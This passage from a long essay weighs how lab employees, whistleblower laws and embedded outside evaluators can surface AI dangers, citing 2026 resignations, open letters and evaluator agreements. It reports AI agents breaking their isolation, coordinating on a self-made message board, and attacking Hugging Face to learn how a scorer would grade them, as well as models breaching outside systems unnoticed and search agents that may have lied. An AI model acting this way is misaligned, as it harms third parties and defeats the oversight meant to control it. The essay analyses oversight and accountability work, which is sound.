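Ana still has her test results after the chief executive overrules her. She can use them in her own research or take what she learned to another job. But to affect this release, her finding has to reach someone who can stop the launch without his consent.

In the earlier formula, *q* is the chance that an outside route does this. If Ana has found a serious flaw, a successful warning saves 90 (the loss of 100 from release, less 10 for the delay), so her knowledge is now worth 90*q*. If *q* is 0.1, that comes to 9. If there is no outside route, her knowledge is worth nothing for this release, however good her evidence is.

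After the override, she can also report that the leadership heard about the model's flaw and went ahead. A regulator or a court may find this more useful than the test itself. When two OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring became public after the Hugging Face attack, the executives' reply that the tests had to go ahead quickly was as revealing as the employees' warning.

Sidelining an employee weakens the knowledge argument more than overruling her does, because she stops learning new results. Suppose the leadership never listens to Ana, *q* is 0.1, and she tests four models a year. Each test has an expected value of 0.45, so two years of testing are worth 3.6. If the lab takes her off testing after the first model, she contributes 0.45 and then nothing. This comparison overstates what an overruled employee contributes, since it assumes that she can keep using the outside route without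 losing her access. If she resigns to speak freely, she also stops learning new results.

### How long inside knowledge lasts

What an employee knows starts to lose value the day she leaves. Buck Shlegeris's guess that a lab's private information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight gives a rough idea of how fast. If she leaves knowing exactly what outsiders will know 2.5 months later, she has no advantage over them by then. But some secrets come out sooner than others. If each remaining secret has the same chance of coming out every week, and the average wait is 2.5 months, about half will be public within eight weeks and about 9% will still be secret after six months.

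This is only an inference, and it goes beyond the estimate, which was about how valuable inside information is, not how long it stays secret. A former employee may know more than outsiders about her own lab for much longer. Someone who left Anthropic in January 2026 knowing that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors would still have known something outsiders didn't seven months later.

Information can also go out of date while it is still secret, because the lab changes. An engineer who left OpenAI in June 2026 could describe how the company monitored its agents before the Hugging Face attack, but not the safeguards it added afterwards. Her account might mislead an official judging the next model, but it would be just as useful to a court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent in July.

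Knowledge of past decisions therefore stays useful longest, at least for anyone who wants to hold the company to account. What an employee knows about a lab's culture probably stays useful for years too, since habits such as rushing the tests before a launch tend to survive several models. Knowing whom to contact helps only while those people stay at the lab. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left before David Robinson resigned in October 2026. Someone who left a year earlier and wants to report a dangerous model may find that the person they would have called no longer works there.

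### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his reasons. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were racing to be first because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he said that the safety work at the two companies was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, not that it was fake.

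Little of this was new. The closest he came to inside information was saying that many executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). But the fears were well known. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Joe Carlsmith had also published his own estimate of the danger when he joined Anthropic. Lichtenberg observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that others had said much the same as Coxon, and asks why this warning spread when so many hadn't.

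One likely reason is that he gave up money by leaving. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. He was also leaving the industry altogether. People who suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful therefore had less reason to suspect him. But giving up the shares shows only that he was sincere, and he could still be wrong about AI.

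His colleagues also backed him while they still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. Outsiders couldn't easily have learned that, although it is one manager's impression rather than a survey.

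Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) connects it with growing alarm about AI. Senators were then discussing whether to make developers show that they take reasonable precautions. Evidence that he changed a decision is harder to find. Members of Congress had already introduced two of the bills listed in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) in July, one for audits of AI developers and one for a way of shutting dangerous systems down. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a proposed ban on superintelligence. Two other representatives announced a bill on AI agents the day after Coxon's post, but they gave the Hugging Face attack as their example. On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that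 AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and the House had only that week to act before it recessed until after the midterm elections.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei had already signed a petition in July asking for the means to slow down.

Robinson's authority differed from Coxon's because he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and worked on its safety rules and reports. He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's culture starts from confidence that the company can solve problems as they arise. He was criticising "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when something goes wrong, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted precautions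 closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, and new science to make sure that more capable models behave well when nobody is watching.

Robinson admitted that a resignation like his had become "something of a cliché". OpenAI describes its iterative approach openly, and the public already knew about the Hugging Face attack. Robinson added the judgement of someone who had watched a dozen launches up close. That judgement deserves weight, but a regulator can't do much with it, because a complaint about "unimpeded optimism" doesn't identify a model to test or a broken rule. OpenAI replied that it holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, but it had reasons to do both before Robinson left.

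Coxon and Robinson therefore mainly lent credibility to known concerns. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, revealed a specific company practice. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. After the press reported this, OpenAI backed down. Anyone could understand the practice without knowing how a model works, and OpenAI could end it with a single decision, which is far easier than ending a race to superintelligence.

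### What a former employee may say

An employee who has promised to keep her lab's secrets, but hasn't promised not to criticise it, can say publicly that the lab is reckless. She can't publish the transcript that convinced her unless the law or her contract makes an exception, and she would need a lawyer to find out whether one applies.

This may be partly why people who resign usually offer opinions rather than documents. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude that Coxon and Robinson had nothing more to tell. Readers can't tell whether they knew of dangerous results and kept them confidential or knew only what they wrote.

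Confidentiality also makes a true warning less convincing. If Ana announces that she resigned because her lab is about to release a dangerous model, she is asking people to trust her. The lab can answer that it tested the model thoroughly and disagrees with her. Her transcript might settle the matter, but she has promised not to share it.

She might instead tell friends outside the lab in confidence. Joe Rogero thinks the benefits of this are even more doubtful than those of a public warning, because she may share only some of what she knows and her seniority limits what she can tell them. Her friends also can't publish what she told them without exposing her, and officials have little reason to act on a rumour.

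### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees who don't want to resign can speak out together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years.

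The statement is a poor example of employees getting around an unwilling leadership. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Staff and executives were making a joint request to the government, partly because they thought that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, so an employee could sign without contradicting her boss.

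The signatories also didn't need to reveal any secrets. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which the companies had been saying themselves. The letter was valuable because of how many people signed it and who they were. One worried researcher may be unusually anxious, but it is harder to say that about 1,200 people who build the systems for a living.

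Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. But they were also investigating attacks by their own models at the time, and would probably have paused something anyway. The letter's request to the government was less successful. In September, Trump dismissed the calls for regulation by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever wanted rules that would bankrupt them.

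In an earlier letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. An overruled employee bound by such an agreement has already told the company and can't raise her concerns with anyone else.

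The difference between 13 signatures and 1,200 doesn't prove that fear kept people from signing in 2024, since AI was much less capable then and fewer employees may have been worried. But an open letter attracts the most signatures when leadership approves of it, which is when staff least need a way around leadership.

### Reports to an authority

A government agency can solve some of these problems. It can receive a transcript without publishing it, ask the company for more, and sometimes act on what it learns. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the figure ended up in a lawsuit. That information came from the company itself, but the example shows that information can have much more effect once someone with legal powers has it.

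An employee who makes such a report needs protection from her employer. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks that worry lab employees aren't illegal. An override usually isn't illegal either. OpenAI's own framework allows its leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so an employee who reports an override may be reporting something the company's rules permit.

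California's AI safety law, SB 53, includes protections for whistleblowers. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Someone on a product team who comes across a dangerous result should check whether the law covers her before she reports the result, because she can't take the report back.

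Congress has considered going further. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors too. As Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains, it covers two kinds of report:

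- a security vulnerability, meaning a failure that could let someone steal or hack certain AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it;
- an AI violation, meaning a breach of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public.

The words about failing to respond matter most to someone like Ana. If she had warned of a specific danger and the chief executive had launched the model anyway, she might be able to report the override itself. He would answer that he had weighed her advice and responded appropriately, and a court might have to decide whether he had, but she would be protected if she reasonably believed he hadn't.

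An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, she could get her job back with double back pay, and she could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. She would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who expose securities fraud.

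Even this bill wouldn't protect every kind of warning. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Chris Coons's office describes the problem as agreements that discourage people from disclosing information to the federal government, including Congress. The bill may not cover a post on X like Coxon's. Coxon had also already resigned, so he had no job to protect.

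Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. A separate discussion draft from June, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also contains a section against retaliation. Until Congress passes such a measure, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has little federal protection.

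Even with a law against retaliation, the company's motive for dismissing her can also be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. As with the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, outsiders can't tell who is right. Colleagues considering a report of their own may assume the dismissal was retaliation and keep quiet.

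The success rate of reports to an authority is hard to estimate because an agency may act on one without revealing its source. Resignations are easier to study because everyone can see when one attracts millions of readers but leads to no new law. But an unpublicized report with a transcript attached may well have a higher *q*.

### Joining a lab in order to warn

Some people go further and take a lab job so that they can raise the alarm if something terrible is about to happen. Rogero agrees that somebody should be in a position to do this, but he has three objections to it as a reason for joining. The events of 2026 support some of these objections better than others.

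He expects labs to keep the most important information for senior researchers and to restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some current employees already say in private that they would blow the whistle on an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. Marks's remark that senior people at Anthropic are more worried fits this if they worry because they know more. Another possible explanation is that people who took the danger seriously early on joined early and rose further.

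Seniority seems to matter less for knowing how models behave. A fairly junior tester may be the first to read the logs and transcripts that contain signs an agent has escaped. For three months, nobody at Anthropic, executives included, noticed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Coxon wasn't an executive, yet he heard what executives said in private. However, only a few people might know about a plan to keep a powerful model secret.

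The other half of this objection is stronger. More than 1,300 lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and many of them would presumably consider speaking up in an emergency. One more potential whistleblower at Anthropic or OpenAI adds little unless she would see something the others wouldn't, or speak up when they stayed silent. She might add much more at a careless company with only ten worried employees.

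Rogero also thinks that an insider can usually blow the whistle only once. Even if the law stopped a lab from dismissing her, the lab would probably move her away from sensitive research. She would have to choose her moment carefully, and might wait too long. Coxon and Robinson gave up their access when they spoke. Hubinger and Marks kept theirs, at least at first, but they were confirming fears that their chief executive had expressed in public, so they gave Anthropic little reason to object.

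A whistleblower can keep speaking after she leaves. Kokotajlo still warns people about AI, and his best-known work, *AI 2027*, came out after he left OpenAI. But she can't supply new facts from inside the lab, so the case for waiting depends on how likely she is to find something worse. Ana tests four models a year and one in twenty has a serious flaw, so she will find one about every five years. If she keeps quiet about this flaw to save her warning for a worse one, she may never give the warning.

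The events of 2026 best support the objection that a warning has to be clear to outsiders. Rogero doubts that there will be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious. He thinks the labs are already taking enormous risks in plain sight, so it is hard to know what further evidence would persuade a politician or the public. Coxon reached an audience that hardly any researcher has had, but he couldn't show them anything they could check. No insider had to vouch for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim was another company that could say what had happened. Members of Congress cited the attack, and state attorneys general demanded documents.

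An insider may therefore be most useful after outsiders learn that something has gone wrong. They will want to know who warned of it, how the leadership responded and whether it could happen again, and an insider whose advice the lab rejected can tell them. Her account would come too late to prevent the first accident. But this kind of knowledge goes out of date most slowly, so she could still provide it a year after leaving the lab, as long as she told someone with the authority to ask for the emails.

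## Getting inside knowledge without taking the job

The knowledge argument for joining a lab fails if people can get the same information more easily without joining. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but for an independent organisation, are a practical test of this. If they can learn what Ana knows, then getting inside knowledge doesn't require a job at the lab or any say in what it does.

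Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access in September 2026. Dario Amodei proposed it in his essay calling for slower development, and Anthropic committed to it. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The agreements that followed differed greatly.

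### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they can use the same kinds of tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

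The rule about architecture may not hinder METR much, since Buck Shlegeris ranks architecture and algorithms last among the secrets that matter for safety. It would hinder METR more if Anthropic adopted a design that hid a model's reasoning from people, because an evaluator would need to know about that.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Ana has no comparable right to publish what she learns at her lab, so in this respect an evaluator can do more with inside knowledge than an employee can.

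So far only METR has this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

1. **Narrow reviews.** Evaluators investigate a limited question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
2. **Wider information.** Evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public.
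3. **Employee-like access.** Evaluators work inside the company and have similar publication rights to those in the middle tier.

Much like an employee, an evaluator in the lowest tier could discover something alarming and be unable to tell the public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

The companies didn't offer these rights readily. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The dispute is hard to settle because an evaluator judging a risk may need exactly the information that a company considers valuable property.

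Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A lab therefore can't pay METR more for a favorable report, but it could choose not to invite METR back after a critical one.

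### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The table compares the pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. OpenAI's employees use Slack to message one another.

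| Evaluator | Length and scope | Access to staff and messages | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people; Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR may question publicly |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months; whether models could secretly work against their developers | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved; no Slack | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be left out |
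| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still to be agreed | No Slack; contact with staff unclear | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks from early December; the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved; no Slack | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
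| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | No Slack; contact with staff unclear | Some findings as the work progresses |

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI gets in touch, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding a problem therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved her.

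OpenAI can also keep information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why OpenAI has refused a particular request.

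Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because readers may suspect the worst if it refuses.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will see raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and tests, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI pays for the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff, and OpenAI must approve each participant.

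Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the ones outsiders know least about. Its staff may learn a great deal about such a model in December but be unable to tell the public any of it.

METR has much less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It can set its own priorities and decide what to look for, but only within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to study incidents inside the company.

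Goodfire's position is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He is still glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer without telling outsiders much about them.

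### Altman's promise and the pilots

OpenAI's critics say none of this is employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. She also objects that no evaluator can see Slack, where employees talk to each other.

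The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed before the announcement agree with her. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating over this when Altman had already promised so much more, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they had also worked with outside evaluators there and seen how the company treated them.

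OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

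The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Even Transluce, which has good reason to be polite about OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In its reply, OpenAI gives sensible reasons for starting small but doesn't explain why Altman promised more. The company may still keep the promise. It plans to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

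Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who studies one training run may learn exactly how a model misbehaved and still not know whether Altman rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice about it. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so it could reveal a decision like that.

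### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had let outsiders in once before, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days on the company's premises and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had made. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how an automated scorer would judge their test answers rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could report publicly that someone had broken in, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

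The original plan was for a two-day visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and, on the third visit, gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by whether an agent had used the message board. They say they substantially deepened their understanding each time and had to revise the report. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had to describe the attack from a much smaller and possibly atypical sample.

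Most of what they missed was outside the agreement. They and OpenAI had settled on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had requested the question about the test. The investigators did not examine:

- how the behaviour arose during training;
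- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- whether the company's planned remedies would be effective.

They also didn't examine whether anyone had warned the leadership. The public learned from journalists that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring months earlier. An evaluator with access to old messages and freedom to interview staff might have found those emails.

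Being employees wouldn't have solved all of the investigators' problems. They couldn't question the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to search it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that the study was hardly complete. That is fair, but OpenAI's staff had the same mass of transcripts to understand, and their investigation was still going on.

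Redactions also did little damage in this case. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. The redacted material included information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

According to The Decoder, METR had previously said that investigating the root causes of such an incident could take weeks or months. Six days were enough to find out what the agents had done, which the public badly needed to know, but not why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would do it.

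### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. This work began before the embedded arrangement, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes the two as separate in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study is therefore evidence of what deep access can achieve, but it doesn't test the October terms.

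METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and said this number was also very uncertain.

Some of this was already public. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Yet many well-informed outsiders were surprised. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because people inside the labs had been saying for months that progress was getting faster. METR's access probably changed minds partly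 because it let an outside group confirm what Anthropic had said.

The public also learned about unreleased models sooner than it might have. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR's report described two more, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October. The public could read about Model 4 on 5 November, about two months at most after its training ended, which is slightly less than Shlegeris's 2.5 months. But the public got only an outline of the model, while some employees were using it every day.

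Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

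In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. METR could point this out openly, while an employee who did so would probably have had to reveal a confidential document.

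METR couldn't show readers most of its reasons for the broader finding, however. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says the evidence is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

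He may be right, but then readers have to trust METR, whose own team disagreed about some of the evidence. METR's staff got the knowledge without joining Anthropic, but everyone else got only their conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, whereas the October agreement allows redactions only in defined categories. METR's first assessment under the new terms will show how much difference that makes.

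### Publishing without the power to stop

None of the terms announced so far lets an evaluator delay a release or halt a training run. At Anthropic, METR can publish an assessment and object to redactions. Apollo, METR and Goodfire can report what they find at OpenAI. If a lab's leadership reads a report and carries on, the evaluator has no further formal power over the decision.

Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee, whose members include Paul Christiano, can review OpenAI's release decisions. It will receive Transluce's complete findings, including results on internal-only models that the public can't see. So although Transluce can't stop anything itself, it can inform people who have some chance of doing so.

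Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison works well for access but less well for power. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR has to persuade Anthropic, or persuade someone else to pressure it.

Published findings can create that pressure, but they often come too late for the decision they concern. METR's review of the August risk report appeared in November and assessed models from July. Transluce's six weeks will end in January at the earliest, and it can't publish findings about a model until OpenAI has released it. These reports are more useful for the next decision, or for legislators deciding what to require of every lab.

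### What outside access leaves for employees

If a regulator has a 10% chance of stopping the launch, Ana's knowledge of a serious flaw is still worth 9 after an override. But if an embedded evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the same flaw in time and telling the same regulator, Ana's knowledge adds something only in the other 40% of cases, so it is worth 3.6.

That calculation depends on what the evaluator may see and say. If the flaw is in an internal-only model at OpenAI and the evaluator is from Transluce, the regulator won't read about it in the published report, so Ana's knowledge is still worth 9. Because METR can already see more at Anthropic and publish more of it, a job there adds less to what people outside the company know than a similar job at OpenAI.

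Evaluators also have an advantage over employees because they can see inside more than one lab. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. Each company approved what METR disclosed about it.

But very few people can take this route. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. Someone who wants to know how labs train their models so that she can design her own experiments may still learn more as an employee, because a redacted report probably won't contain the details she needs. The knowledge argument is now strongest for people who would use the information inside the lab, and much weaker for anyone who planned to tell the world what they learned.

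Outside evaluation weakens the influence argument less than the knowledge argument. Ben has influence because the chief executive trusts him, and reading an evaluator's report doesn't give an outsider that trust. An adviser whose influence comes only from knowing more than the board may lose some of it once an evaluator tells the board the same things. Someone with formal authority, or with the skill to build a safeguard that the company will use, loses none. But she has to support her claim to influence by saying which decisions she expects to change, because how much she would learn doesn't support it.

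An employee can change how much evaluators learn. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. An employee who explains where the data came from, or tells an evaluator which question to ask, may do more for public knowledge than she could by resigning. At OpenAI she must now be on the approved list before doing either, and she knows that the company has dismissed people after disputes over what they shared with outsiders.
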